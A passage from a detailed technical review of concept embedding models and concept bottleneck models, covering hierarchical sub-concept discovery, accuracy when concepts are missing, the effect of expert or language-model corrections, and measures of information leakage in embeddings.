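Confirming a positive sub-concept also confirms its parent and sets the probabilities of the other positive sub-concepts to zero. Denying a positive sub-concept sets only its own probability to zero. The last row assumes that the model then recalculates the parent's probability with the same formula.

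The rule for confirming a sub-concept works for digits, which exclude one another, but not for vegetables, which can appear together. If a kitchen contains onions and carrots, confirming the onions removes the carrots' vector from the mixture. The discovery step doesn't prevent this, because sparse autoencoder features can overlap.

The formula for the parent also assumes that the list of sub-concepts is complete. If a developer kept only onions and carrots, a kitchen whose only vegetables were courgettes should have a p⁺ near zero, which would limit the probability of "contains vegetables" to about one half. In the tests, however, HiCEMs' average AUC on the broad concepts was at most 0.02 below that of CEMs, so any problem was small.

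### Accuracy and corrections

The researchers tested HiCEMs on the digit task, coloured shapes, CUB, AwA2 and PseudoKitchens, their own set of computer-generated kitchen scenes. In PseudoKitchens, the label is one of ten recipes, the broad concepts include "contains fruit", and the withheld concepts include "contains apples". Every model used the same frozen CLIP image network.

| | Digits | Shapes | CUB | AwA2 | Kitchens |
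|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-concept AUC, HiCEM | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sub-concept AUC, HiCEM without discovered labels | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Label accuracy (%), CEM | 92 | 89 | 76 | 98 | 66 |
| Label accuracy (%), CEM with sub-concepts added | 93 | 87 | 79 | 98 | 66 |
| Label accuracy (%), HiCEM | 92 | 87 | 74 | 98 | 65 |

The second row is a control with the same architecture but no labels for its sub-concepts. The researchers matched its units to the bank afterwards. The discovered labels did better than the control in every case, and the digit score is also well above the 0.79 available from the parents. The results for CUB and AwA2 are weaker evidence because concept values in those datasets follow the species, so a feature that recognises a few species with red crowns could match "red crown" without representing colour.

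The paper does not report how many bank concepts had a match. In the 2024 experiments, all ten discovered concepts had a match on three datasets and nine of ten did on the fourth, but two or three of each ten were duplicates.

HiCEMs lost at most 2 points of label accuracy compared with plain CEMs. A CEM that receives the same discovered labels as ordinary extra concepts is a fairer comparison for the hierarchy itself, and on CUB it was 5 points more accurate than the HiCEM. One likely reason is its wider bottleneck, since it passes on a separate embedding for each sub-concept, whereas a HiCEM combines them into one per parent.

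Correcting discovered sub-concepts tended to raise a HiCEM's label accuracy, and on CUB and the kitchens the gain was larger than in the CEM with the same labels. Some corrections had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. Corrections could also lower accuracy in the control model, which was not trained to match its sub-concepts to their intended meanings. Correcting the broad concepts worked about equally well in HiCEMs and CEMs.

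When the researchers replaced the digit embeddings with artificial ones that encoded each digit perfectly, the sub-concept AUC rose from 0.93 to 1.00, which suggests that the errors came mainly from the CEM's embeddings. They also replaced the autoencoders with clustering, which makes the sub-concepts of a parent mutually exclusive. Clustering raised the AUC on CUB to 0.90 and lowered it on the kitchens to 0.86, but it used a different matching rule and needed more computation.

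### Whether people recognise the sub-concepts

The only test with people used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The CEM learned 55 broad concepts, such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle", taken from a dictionary of word relations. To name a sub-concept, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the CLIP embeddings of images with and without it. They then used the classifier to score the CLIP embeddings of 20,000 common English words and chose the highest-scoring word.

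Twenty participants judged whether each sub-concept's name was an example of its parent concept. They said yes 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for random words. The paper reports 67.9 per cent, which includes answers that the two names meant the same thing. Those answers show that the name is relevant, but not that it is finer than the parent. Participants also judged whether an image showed the named sub-concept. They said yes 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for random images.

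People therefore recognised many of the sub-concepts, but they rejected 39 per cent of the image labels. Either the label or the automatically generated name could have been wrong in these cases, and the study cannot distinguish between the two. The controls were also easy to reject because they were random photographs, which usually show no vehicle when the sub-concept is "ships". Photographs of other vehicles would have tested whether the method had divided the parent concept correctly. The participants were volunteers, mostly students and colleagues of the researchers, along with friends and family.

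### Adding a third level

In *Digging Deeper* (March 2026), Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik extended the method to find sub-concepts of sub-concepts, such as "red apple" under "apple" under "fruit". Their model, Deep-HiCEM, can represent a hierarchy of any depth, but they tested only two discovered levels.

The discovery step uses a hierarchical sparse autoencoder, in which each main feature has its own finer features that can be active only when the main feature is active. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues developed this idea for language models in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025). In those models, a vector for "corgi" can be the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The version for CEMs has 4,096 main features with 512 finer features each, or about 2.1 million finer features for each group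 of embeddings.

Deep-HiCEM also gives each sub-concept its own active and inactive embeddings, with further modules inside if it has sub-concepts of its own. The model joins the sub-concepts' mixtures end to end, and one layer compresses them into the parent's embedding, so onions and carrots stay separate until that layer. The parent's probability comes directly from its two preliminary vectors and no longer depends on a complete list of sub-concepts. But the probabilities can now contradict each other. For example, the model can rate "apple" as likely and "fruit" as unlikely.

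For the test, the researchers changed the kitchen recipes so that the label depended on the variety of some ingredients. Apple crumble, for example, uses one kind of apple and salad uses the other four. More than half of the 13 varieties had a match in every run. The average AUC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. A model that detects apples but cannot tell red from green would also score above 0.5 on "red apple", so the 0.79 average does not show how well the model separates varieties.

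The extra level lowered label accuracy by at most 1 point on any dataset compared with a HiCEM. But corrections became less reliable, and some lowered accuracy, particularly on the kitchens. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) independently tested six kinds of autoencoder trained on general image embeddings. In the design by Muchane and colleagues, finer features were active only alongside their parents, as intended, but they were almost never more specific than those parents. Making one feature depend on another therefore does not ensure that it represents a subtype of the other's concept. The study did not test CEM embeddings, where a human label fixes the top level, so the result may not carry over to them.

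### How much of the extra information has a name

On the digit task, a complete set of sub-concepts would identify both digits and so determine their sum, which is the label. The two broad concepts alone allow only 27 per cent accuracy. A scalar CBM trained on the discovered labels would show how much of that gap they close, but the researchers did not include one.

The control without discovered labels reached 93 per cent accuracy, so the model can use the information in the embeddings without recognisable sub-concepts. The HiCEM's 92 per cent accuracy therefore does not show whether it relies on them. The network computes the vector for "first digit is 6" from the picture, and that vector can encode more than the digit's identity. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such extra information can be useful, but a list of sub-concept probabilities does not show it.

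The 2024 experiments show that a discovered concept's name can describe it incompletely. One discovered concept matched "second digit is 1", but the second digit was a 3 in about a tenth of the pictures with that label. The first digit in the pictures with that label was also 0 much less often than in the full training data, so whether a picture belonged to the cluster depended partly on its first digit.

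## Accuracy and intervention response when concepts are missing

Removing labelled concepts from the training data reduces a scalar CBM's accuracy far more than a CEM's. On photographs of birds and animals, scalar models lost about 10 to 15 points and CEMs lost about 1 to 4. The CEM's advantage varies considerably by task and can shrink or disappear once a person corrects the concepts.

### Repeated comparisons on ordinary test data

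Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the models on complete and incomplete concept sets in two papers. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) trained each model five times and tested three ways of training a scalar CBM. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) trained each model three times, and its main comparison included a jointly trained scalar CBM that used probabilities. The table gives label accuracy in per cent before any corrections, except for the digit sums, where it gives AUC.

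| Task | Concepts supplied | Study | Scalar, probabilities | Scalar, logits | Scalar, independent | ProbCBM | CEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | All 112 | 2023 | 75.0 | 78.2 | 60.3 | – | 79.0 | – |
| CUB | All 112 | 2025 | 71.0 | – | – | 68.2 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| CUB | 22 | 2023 | 59.7 | 68.4 | 44.8 | – | 75.5 | – |
| CUB | A quarter | 2025 | 56.5 | – | – | 60.6 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
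| AwA2 | All 85 | 2025 | 87.5 | – | – | 85.3 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| AwA2 | 9 | 2025 | 76.3 | – | – | 67.1 | 90.1 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 143 from CLIP | 2025 | 77.0 | – | – | 64.8 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| CelebA | 6 of 8 | 2023 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.3 | – | 31.0 | – |
| CelebA | 6 of 8 | 2025 | 24.2 | – | – | 31.7 | 34.9 | 35.6 |
| Digit sums (AUC) | All 12 digits | 2023 | 79.3 | 86.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.1 | – |
| Digit sums (AUC) | 8 of 12 digits | 2023 | 76.6 | 84.0 | 86.5 | – | 86.6 | – |

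In 2023, the CEM's accuracy with all the bird concepts was less than 1 percentage point higher than that of the best scalar CBM. With 22 concepts, it was 7 points higher than the logit CBM's and 16 points higher than the probability CBM's. The main 2025 comparison included only the probability CBM, so its 18-point gap on incomplete CUB probably overstates the CEM's lead over the best scalar design. However, the logit CBM is unreliable, because its accuracy on incomplete CUB had a standard deviation of 8 points between runs.

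The scalar models predicted the supplied bird concepts almost as well as the CEM did. On incomplete CUB, the average concept AUC was 93.6 per cent for the scalar CBM with probabilities and 94.7 per cent for the CEM in 2023, and 88.2 and 89.4 per cent in 2025. The loss in label accuracy therefore comes mostly from information that the supplied concepts leave out.

That explanation fits CelebA less well. In the 2025 results, the scalar CBM's concept AUC on CelebA was 80.1 per cent and the CEM's was 87.8 per cent, so the scalar model was also worse at predicting the six attributes it had labels for. ProbCBM matched the CEM's concept AUC and came within about 3 points of its label accuracy. Part of the CEM's lead on CelebA may therefore come from better predictions of the labelled attributes.

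On the digit sums, removing concepts reduced the CEM's lead over the independent scalar CBM from 2.5 points to 0.1. Four of the twelve digits went up to 2, four up to 4 and four up to 9. The incomplete version kept 54 of the 72 concepts, which is possible only if all four of the largest digits kept their labels. The four unlabelled digits could add at most 14 to a sum that can reach 60, and they account for about 15 per cent of its variance if all values are equally common, so the task label depended on them very little.

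A vector for each concept is not enough to make up for missing concepts. On incomplete AwA2, ProbCBM was 9 percentage points less accurate than the scalar CBM, probably because the label does not shape its concept vectors. The hybrid CBM came close to the CEM without paired embeddings, reaching 72.1 per cent accuracy on incomplete CUB and 89.4 per cent on incomplete AwA2. The 2025 study also tested post-hoc CBMs, which turn an existing network into a concept-based model. Adding a direct path around the concepts raised their accuracy on incomplete AwA2 from 75.8 to 89.6 per cent.

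### The effect of a stronger label predictor

Most of the image comparisons used a linear label predictor, which can limit a scalar CBM's accuracy even when no concepts are missing. De Santis and colleagues separated the effect of the linear predictor from that of missing concepts by testing scalar CBMs with one and two layers after the concepts. Every model received the same fixed features from a pretrained network, and the scalar CBMs also trained with RandInt. The table gives label accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

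| | Sum of two digits | CelebA, three attributes | Restaurant reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 67.6 | 64.7 | 80.2 | 87.0 |
| Scalar, one layer | 44.2 | 49.8 | 63.7 | 87.3 |
| Scalar, two layers | 68.6 | 51.0 | 72.5 | 86.5 |
| ProbCBM | 27.3 | 51.6 | 77.9 | 85.9 |
| CEM | 69.8 | 64.5 | 80.1 | 86.8 |
| V-CEM | 73.1 | 64.5 | 79.6 | 87.9 |

On the digit task, the second layer closed 24 points of the 26-point gap between the scalar CBM and the CEM. The concept set is complete because the digits determine their sum, so the embeddings had been compensating for a weak label predictor.

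A single layer can in principle add two digits, a and b. If every value of each digit has its own concept, the score 2y(a + b) − y² for a possible sum y is a weighted sum of the concepts, and it is highest when y = a + b. But this works badly when the model is unsure of a digit. If the first digit is equally likely to be 4 or 9 and the second is 1, the layer treats the first digit as 6.5 and gives the highest scores to 7 and 8, although only 5 and 10 are possible. A second layer can learn to avoid this error, which may explain part of its benefit.

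On CelebA, the second layer closed only 1 point of the CEM's 15-point lead. The concepts were beard, youth, attractiveness, smile, slightly open mouth, lipstick and high cheekbones, and the models had to predict wavy hair, black hair and sex. Lipstick and beards help predict sex, but none of the concepts describes head hair. All the models predicted about 83 per cent of the concepts correctly, so better concept predictions cannot explain the CEM's lead. Debot and colleagues found the same contrast between digits and faces in the tests described earlier.

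The restaurant result is less certain. The second layer closed about half the gap, but the two-layer model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points. On film reviews, and in telling odd digits from even ones, the scalar CBMs were about as accurate as the CEM with either label predictor.

Correcting concepts slightly lowered the scalar CBMs' accuracy on CelebA and the restaurant reviews, even without noise. De Santis and colleagues suggest that low concept accuracy on these tasks, about 80 per cent, caused the drop. But low concept accuracy alone should give corrections more errors to fix. A more likely cause is that the predicted values also held information about the missing concepts, which was lost when the true values replaced them.

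### A benchmark with a known labelling rule

With real photographs, nobody knows exactly how the label depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem with computer-generated drawings of robots, which the models must classify as "Glorps" or "Drents". In the main version, the probability of a Glorp is σ(4.2s), where

s = 6n + 8·(pointed feet) − 3·(knees) − 2·(elbows) − 16.5.

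Each bracket is 1 if the robot has the feature and 0 if not, and n is how many of five other features it has: a closed mouth, a round head, a round body, antennae and triangular ears. A robot with n = 2 and neither knees nor elbows scores 3.5 with pointed feet and −4.5 with flat feet, so its label is almost certain once the shape of its feet is known.

The models trained on 3,800 images of 32 by 32 pixels, too coarse to show knees reliably. The researchers compared several concept sets, two of which matter most here:

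- The near-complete set has seven concepts and covers everything in the rule except elbows.
- The incomplete set has twelve. It replaces "pointed feet" with six specific foot shapes, the ones an annotator would find in the training images.

The test images contain ten foot shapes in equal numbers, so all six foot concepts in the incomplete set are false for 40 per cent of the test robots. For these robots, the concepts do not show whether the feet are pointed. Counting every combination of features shows that the true concept values alone allow an accuracy of at most about 93 per cent with the near-complete set and 87 per cent with the incomplete one.

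The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. "Corrected" means an adviser could answer for every concept, but only on robots where the estimated chance that the answers would change the label was more than 20 per cent. The scalar CBM's label predictor learned from true concept values, and the CEM used RandInt. An ordinary network reached about 88 per cent.

| Concept set | Model | Not corrected | Corrected with true values | Corrected by simulated expert | Corrected by language model |
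|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete | Scalar CBM | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| | CEM | 84.2 | 89.2 | 84.6 | 82.1 |
| | ProbCBM | 86.8 | 90.2 | 84.3 | 82.3 |
| | ECBM | 87.3 | 91.0 | 85.4 | 84.7 |
| Incomplete | Scalar CBM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| | CEM | 85.8 | 87.6 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| | ProbCBM | 86.1 | 86.1 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| | ECBM | 74.0 | 84.3 | 74.2 | 75.7 |

With the near-complete concept set, the scalar CBM and the CEM were equally accurate before intervention, but the scalar CBM improved more when given the true concept values. With the incomplete set, intervention reduced the CEM's lead from 8 points to 2. The corrected scalar CBM came close to the highest accuracy its concepts allow. With the incomplete set, no concept-based model was more accurate than the ordinary network, even after correction.

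This is a much smaller advantage than on incomplete AwA2, where the fully corrected CEM led the scalar CBM by 27 points. The AwA2 training photographs show the unlabelled features, which help to identify the species, so training rewards the network for encoding them, whereas the robot training images never show the four new foot shapes. In the four runs examined, the uncorrected CEM correctly classified 90 to 91 per cent of robots with familiar feet, but only 71 to 83 per cent of those with new ones. Embeddings can therefore replace a missing concept label when the feature appears in training and helps to predict the task label. They are much less dependable for a feature that first appears at test time.

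The ECBM's low starting accuracy has a different cause. Removing the concept terms from its training objective raised its accuracy by about 8 points, so learning the incomplete concepts had made its image encoding less useful for predicting the label.

#### Advisers who make mistakes

The simulated expert had an 80 per cent chance of being correct about each concept. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answered from larger images and was also correct about 80 per cent of the time overall. But across the two concept sets, the scalar CBM obtained 42 per cent of the possible gain with the expert's help and only 11 per cent with the language model's.

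Nearly all of this difference came from the knees concept, which the language model got right only half the time and which needed correction most often. With one correction per robot and the near-complete set, the scalar CBM reached 88.6 per cent with the expert and 83.9 with the language model. When the researchers swapped only the two advisers' answers about knees, the figures became 84.0 with the expert and 88.5 with the language model.

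More corrections from a fallible adviser sometimes lowered accuracy. The scalar CBM was 88.6 per cent accurate after one expert correction, but 86.0 per cent accurate when the expert could correct every concept. With the incomplete concept set, full correction by either adviser left the CEM about 1 point less accurate than no correction. The scalar CBM gained about 3 points from the same advisers but remained less accurate than the CEM.

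Part of the CEM's difficulty comes from replacing an uncertain probability with a definite answer. To measure this, the researchers replaced each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. On the robots that received these answers, the accuracy of the CEM with incomplete concepts fell by 18 points on average, while true answers raised it by 9. The scalar CBM's accuracy did not change, because its label predictor already received yes-or-no values. True answers that only confirm a CEM's best guesses can therefore lower its accuracy.

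#### Concepts chosen or labelled by machines

The benchmark includes three cheaper concept sets: the twelve concepts of the incomplete set, labelled by CLIP; concepts written by a language model; and single words ranked by CLIP. Tests on these sets used a version of the scalar CBM designed for automatic labels.

The CEM's embeddings kept its accuracy at 84 to 85 per cent with these sets, compared with 72 to 74 per cent for the scalar CBM. But giving the CEM true answers changed its accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, partly because the selection rule chose only about 5 per cent of robots for correction. Full correction lowered the scalar CBM's accuracy by 6 to 18 points.

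### Why ProbCBM barely responds

A second version of the robot task uses a simpler rule. A robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees. One robot in eight has all three, so always answering "Glorp" is right 87.5 per cent of the time. The table shows accuracy, averaged over four runs, with true answers and the near-complete set, which is complete under this rule.

| | Not corrected | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
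|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar CBM | 83.9 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| CEM | 86.4 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 95.9 |
| ProbCBM | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 91.6 |
| ECBM | 86.9 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 93.7 |

ProbCBM initially classified every robot as a Glorp, and correcting a few concepts hardly changed that. Its detector was at chance on two of the three concepts that decide the label. If the image gives no clue about knees and half the robots have them, the best available prediction is 0.5 for every image. ProbCBM can produce this by making the anchors for "present" (z⁺) and "absent" (z⁻) the same, since every embedding is then equally far from both. Changing a user's answer from "no" to "yes" changes the label predictor's input by z⁺ − z⁻, which is then almost zero.

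The CEM avoids this because, with RandInt, the label penalty can push the active and inactive embeddings apart even if the predicted probability stays at 0.5. The scalar CBM also responds to corrections, because its label predictor has learned from the true values. ProbCBM did much better on CUB, where its detectors work well for most concepts and corrections raised its accuracy to 100 per cent.

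*Measuring What Matters* also tested the six foot shapes under this rule. With every concept corrected, the scalar CBM reached 94.1 per cent and the CEM 92.6. This version contains only the six labelled shapes, which together determine whether the feet are pointed, so the result is not evidence about missing concepts.

### When the concept list is complete

A Sudoku task in the same benchmark tests the models with a complete list of concepts. The models judge whether a finished board is valid. The 27 concepts represent whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. Each model answers only when it is confident enough to meet a target accuracy of 99 per cent, and leaves the other boards to a person.

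| Share of boards answered (%) | Scalar CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Legible digits, no concepts checked | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| Legible digits, all concepts checked | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| Hard-to-read digits, no concepts checked | 58.8 | 36.4 |
| Hard-to-read digits, all concepts checked | 88.5 | 64.7 |

The CEM had no clear advantage over the scalar CBM with legible digits and did much worse when the digits were hard to read. Its results also varied widely between runs. When the concepts determine the label by a simple rule, scalar concept values are enough to predict the label, and embeddings add parameters that must be learned from the same 600 training boards.

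### How far the evidence reaches

CUB and AwA2 assign concepts by species, which makes corrections unusually powerful. *Measuring What Matters* includes a test that uses the original labels of individual photographs. With 25 species and all 312 attributes, full correction raised a scalar CBM's accuracy from 39.6 to only 70.6 per cent in a single run, even though the model had far fewer species to choose from than usual. On a collection of skin images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, full correction raised a scalar CBM's accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 per cent. Neither test included a CEM. The evidence for a CEM's advantage on photographs with human labels for each image comes mainly from CelebA.

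The training sets are also small. The 2023 study had 5,994 bird photographs and set aside a fifth for validation, which left about 24 per species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list dataset size as a limitation. They also kept the same seven groups of bird concepts for every model, so the spread between their runs measures the effect of retraining but not the effect of which concepts are missing. The choice of missing concepts can remove the CEM's lead entirely, as it did with the digit sums.

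The corrections in these tests came from the dataset's own labels, a random process with a fixed error rate and a language model, not from people. Random errors are equally likely on every concept, but people probably make most of their mistakes on features that are hard to see, which are often the ones the model gets wrong too. The robot benchmark suggests that which concepts the errors affect could matter more than overall accuracy, since errors about knees alone removed most of the benefit of the language model's help.

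## Extra information in the embeddings: what is measured and whether it is a defect

A CEM can stay accurate when its concept set is incomplete because its embeddings also hold information outside the given concepts. Researchers disagree about whether this extra information, called leakage, is a defect. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (first released in April 2025 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026) argues that leakage may make CEMs unsuitable for high-risk decisions. Espinosa Zarlenga, the first author of the CEM paper, replied at the ICML conference in July 2026 that some leakage is often necessary when the concept set is incomplete.

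### The harm that critics describe

Parisini and colleagues call a concept-based model interpretable if a person can trace each output to the levels of the named concepts alone. A CEM does not meet this standard because the user sees a list of probabilities, while the label predictor receives vectors. A lizard and a frog can have identical probabilities for "four legs" and "lays eggs" and still get different labels, and the user cannot tell why from the list.

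Their medical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts record. If the model encodes signs of spread in its representation of tumour grade, a clinician who checks the grade will not see that those signs influenced the recommendation. Correcting the grade could also change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

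### Leakage scores for scalar CBMs

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much a predicted concept value reveals about the label with how much the true value reveals. For concept i it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the predicted value, cᵢ is the true value, I is mutual information and H(y) is the entropy of the label. Dividing by H(y) keeps the score between 0 and 1. A negative difference means that the model has learned the concept poorly, and it counts as zero.

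In the reptile task, half the animals are lizards and half are frogs, so H(y) is 1 bit. They all have four legs, so the true value of "four legs" gives no information about the label. If the encoder outputs 0.99 for lizards and 0.80 for frogs, the predicted value determines the label, so the CTL for "four legs" is 1.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes a similar comparison for each pair of concepts:

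ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The subtraction accounts for real connections between concepts. If black crowns and black throats often occur together in real birds, only the extra connection in the model's predictions counts as leakage. A model's overall CTL and ICL are averages over its concepts.

Mutual information has to be estimated from a finite set of examples. Parisini and colleagues used the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger method. For each example, it finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbour on both variables together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable alone. Lower counts indicate that the two variables share more information.

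#### Do the scores predict how a model behaves?

To check the scores, the researchers trained a separate label predictor on the true concept values. From its accuracy they subtracted the original model's accuracy with every concept corrected. A large difference means that the original model's label predictor depended on something other than the true values.

Ordinary accuracy may not reveal this at all. On computer-generated 3D shapes, two scalar CBMs predicted every concept and every label correctly. The one with λ = 0.1 lost nothing by this measure, while the one with λ = 0.01 lost 67 points. Both leakage scores were higher for the model with λ = 0.01. For models that round their concept predictions and train the two parts independently, both scores were close to zero, as they should be.

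Across eight datasets, the correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. The researchers compared both with the oracle impurity score, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and others proposed in 2023. Computing this score involves training a small network for each pair of concepts to predict the true value of one from the model's representation of the other, then measuring how far the results differ from those obtained with true values. Its correlation with the loss of accuracy ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

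CTL had a higher correlation than the impurity score on all eight datasets, but ICL did on only five, although the paper's summary says that both beat it on every dataset. The impurity score was also well above zero even for the rounded models, and it varied between repeated measurements of the same model because each measurement requires training new networks. A companion measure, the niche impurity score, is meant to detect information spread over groups of concepts. It was also high for rounded models, and it tended to be lower for models with more leakage.

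CTL also has a limitation: it examines one concept at a time, so it does not distinguish information that replaces a missing concept from information that repeats a labelled one. In the task where the label is whether at least two of three independent numbers are positive, the true sign of one number supplies 0.19 of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. If a model's value for that sign revealed the label completely, its CTL would be 0.81. But the three true signs together already determine the label, so the bottleneck as a whole would contain no more information about it than a leak-free one.

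### Tests that do not estimate information

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) defines leakage as how much more accurate the best possible predictor is with the model's concept representations than with a leak-free baseline. In its example, a label depends only on an object's position, which the concepts are supposed to exclude, so any accuracy above chance is leakage.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels keep their usual combinations but carry no information about the image or its task label. If the retrained model still predicts the task label well, it must be getting information from somewhere other than the concept labels. A second test replaces all the predicted concept values with the true ones and checks whether accuracy drops. The paper's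 scalar model, LC-CBM, showed no sign of leakage in either test. A label-free CBM, which takes its concept values from a pretrained model instead of human labels, leaked strongly.

A CEM would probably remain accurate after such shuffling, because its active and inactive embeddings could both encode the task label directly. It would then not matter which embedding a meaningless concept label selected.

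The rounding test from the robot benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* can also reveal leakage, because rounding a model's own answers to yes or no adds no new facts. For concepts that a machine had chosen or labelled, rounding lowered accuracy about as much as supplying the true values did. Supplying the true values for those concepts therefore lowered accuracy mainly because it erased leaked information.

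### Leakage in concept embedding models

CTL and ICL do not work directly on a CEM's vectors. Estimates of mutual information are biased by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting an estimate for a single true value from one for a vector of 16 numbers would give a misleading result. Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction and measured what fraction of the label's entropy each mixed embedding removes, averaged over the concepts:

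Ĩ_task = (1/k) Σᵢ I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y),

where ĉᵢ is now the mixture of the active and inactive embeddings. A similar average measures how much each mixture reveals about the true values of the other concepts.

#### Information about the label

CEMs with a higher Ĩ_task had higher label accuracy, while concept accuracy was unrelated to either. The researchers conclude that CEMs rely heavily on task leakage for their performance. They also cite the original CEM paper, where removing up to 90 per cent of the bird concepts left label accuracy almost unchanged.

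This kind of leakage is part of the design. The concept penalty applies only to the probability, so the embeddings can carry any amount of other information as long as the scoring function can predict the concept from them.

#### Information about other concepts

Plots of one concept's embeddings showed clusters that matched the values of the other concepts. Stronger concept supervision generally reduces leakage in scalar CBMs, but in CEMs, a larger concept weight or more frequent RandInt made the vectors better at predicting both their own concept and the others. Leakage in the probabilities fell at the same time, so a user who examined only the probabilities could conclude that the model had little leakage when the vectors still had a lot.

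However, part of this increase may not be leakage, and without a baseline we can't tell how much is. If black crowns and black throats occur together, a vector that gets better at representing the crown also gets better at predicting the throat. This objection matters for CUB, where each species has a fixed set of concept values, but not for the synthetic images whose concepts are independent, since any information about another concept in those vectors is leakage.

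#### Alignment leakage

For any image, one of a concept's two embeddings matches the true value. Parisini and colleagues call this the aligned embedding, and it is the one that a correct intervention selects. They describe a model as having alignment leakage if its aligned embeddings reveal more about the label than its unaligned ones:

Ĩ_align = [Ĩ(c⁺, concept true) − Ĩ(c⁺, concept false)] + [Ĩ(c⁻, concept false) − Ĩ(c⁻, concept true)].

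Each Ĩ is the fraction of the label's entropy that the embedding removes in the named group of images. If aligned embeddings remove 0.9 of that entropy and unaligned ones remove 0.6, the score is 0.6. Each group of images appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a group whose labels are easier to predict does not raise the score by itself.

The score was clearly different from zero on CUB and on a version of the three-number task, but not on two synthetic image datasets or a skin lesion dataset. It was larger when RandInt was frequent and the concept weight was high. RandInt is a plausible cause because it gives the aligned embedding more of the label's gradient. The researchers suggest that corrections may work well in CEMs partly because they switch the model to the more informative vector.

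This is not obviously a fault. The active embedding for "white wings" has to distinguish white-winged species from each other, but it doesn't have to distinguish black-winged species from each other. Specialising the embeddings this way would be a sensible use of the concept, and the model would still tend to have a positive score.

#### A missing check on the CEM results

Leakage scores are supported in scalar CBMs by evidence that they predict how badly a model responds to corrections. The scores cannot be checked this way in CEMs. Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs with severe leakage could match the accuracy of a predictor trained on the true concepts once every concept was corrected, and they concluded that the response to corrections does not measure leakage in these models. They expect related designs, including IntCEM, to have similar problems, although each would need its own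 evaluation.

Their measurements show convincingly that the vectors contain a lot of information about the label. But the claim that this is harmful depends on their definition of interpretability, because they did not find that more leakage makes corrections less effective in CEMs.

### Do concept predictions use the right part of the image?

Even the concept probabilities may not measure the concepts they are named after. For example, a model might predict a bird's tail colour from its head. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests whether each concept prediction depends on the region of the image that shows the concept. The paper treats reliance on the wrong region as a separate problem from leakage, because such a prediction need not encode anything about the label.

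One test searched for image changes outside a concept's region that altered the concept's prediction as much as possible. It used synthetic images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so the shape at one position gave no information about the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the changes moved concept predictions by an average of 0.72 for a CEM, 0.64 for ProbCBM and 1.00 for a seven-layer scalar CBM. All three models had perfect accuracy on the unaltered images.

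A second test compared real images that shared a concept's value and measured how much the predictions for that concept differed. The predictions differed less when the training data contained more combinations of concepts, which suggests that varied data help a model separate one concept from another.

In the third test, the researchers blacked out part of each photograph, covering either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept. The table shows the average change in the concept's predicted probability, in percentage points. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes, and its concepts are whether each of ten kinds of object is present.

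| | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, scalar CBM | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| CUB, CEM | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| CUB, ProbCBM | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| COCO, scalar CBM | 14.4 | 9.5 |
| COCO, CEM | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 2.4 | 0.8 |

A model that relied on the correct part of the image would have a high number in the first column and a low one in the second. On the bird images, the two numbers did not differ much for any model. In one photograph, covering the tail did not change the scalar CBM's prediction of tail colour. The researchers attribute this to the model inferring the colour from the head and body, which CUB encourages by giving all birds of a species the same concept labels.

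Raman and colleagues suggest that the richer representations of CEMs and ProbCBMs could help with this problem. The masking results give little support for that in CEMs. The CEMs' predictions changed less when the researchers covered an unrelated region, but also much less when they hid the concept itself. On COCO, the scalar CBM distinguished the two cases better than the CEM.

### The argument for keeping some leakage

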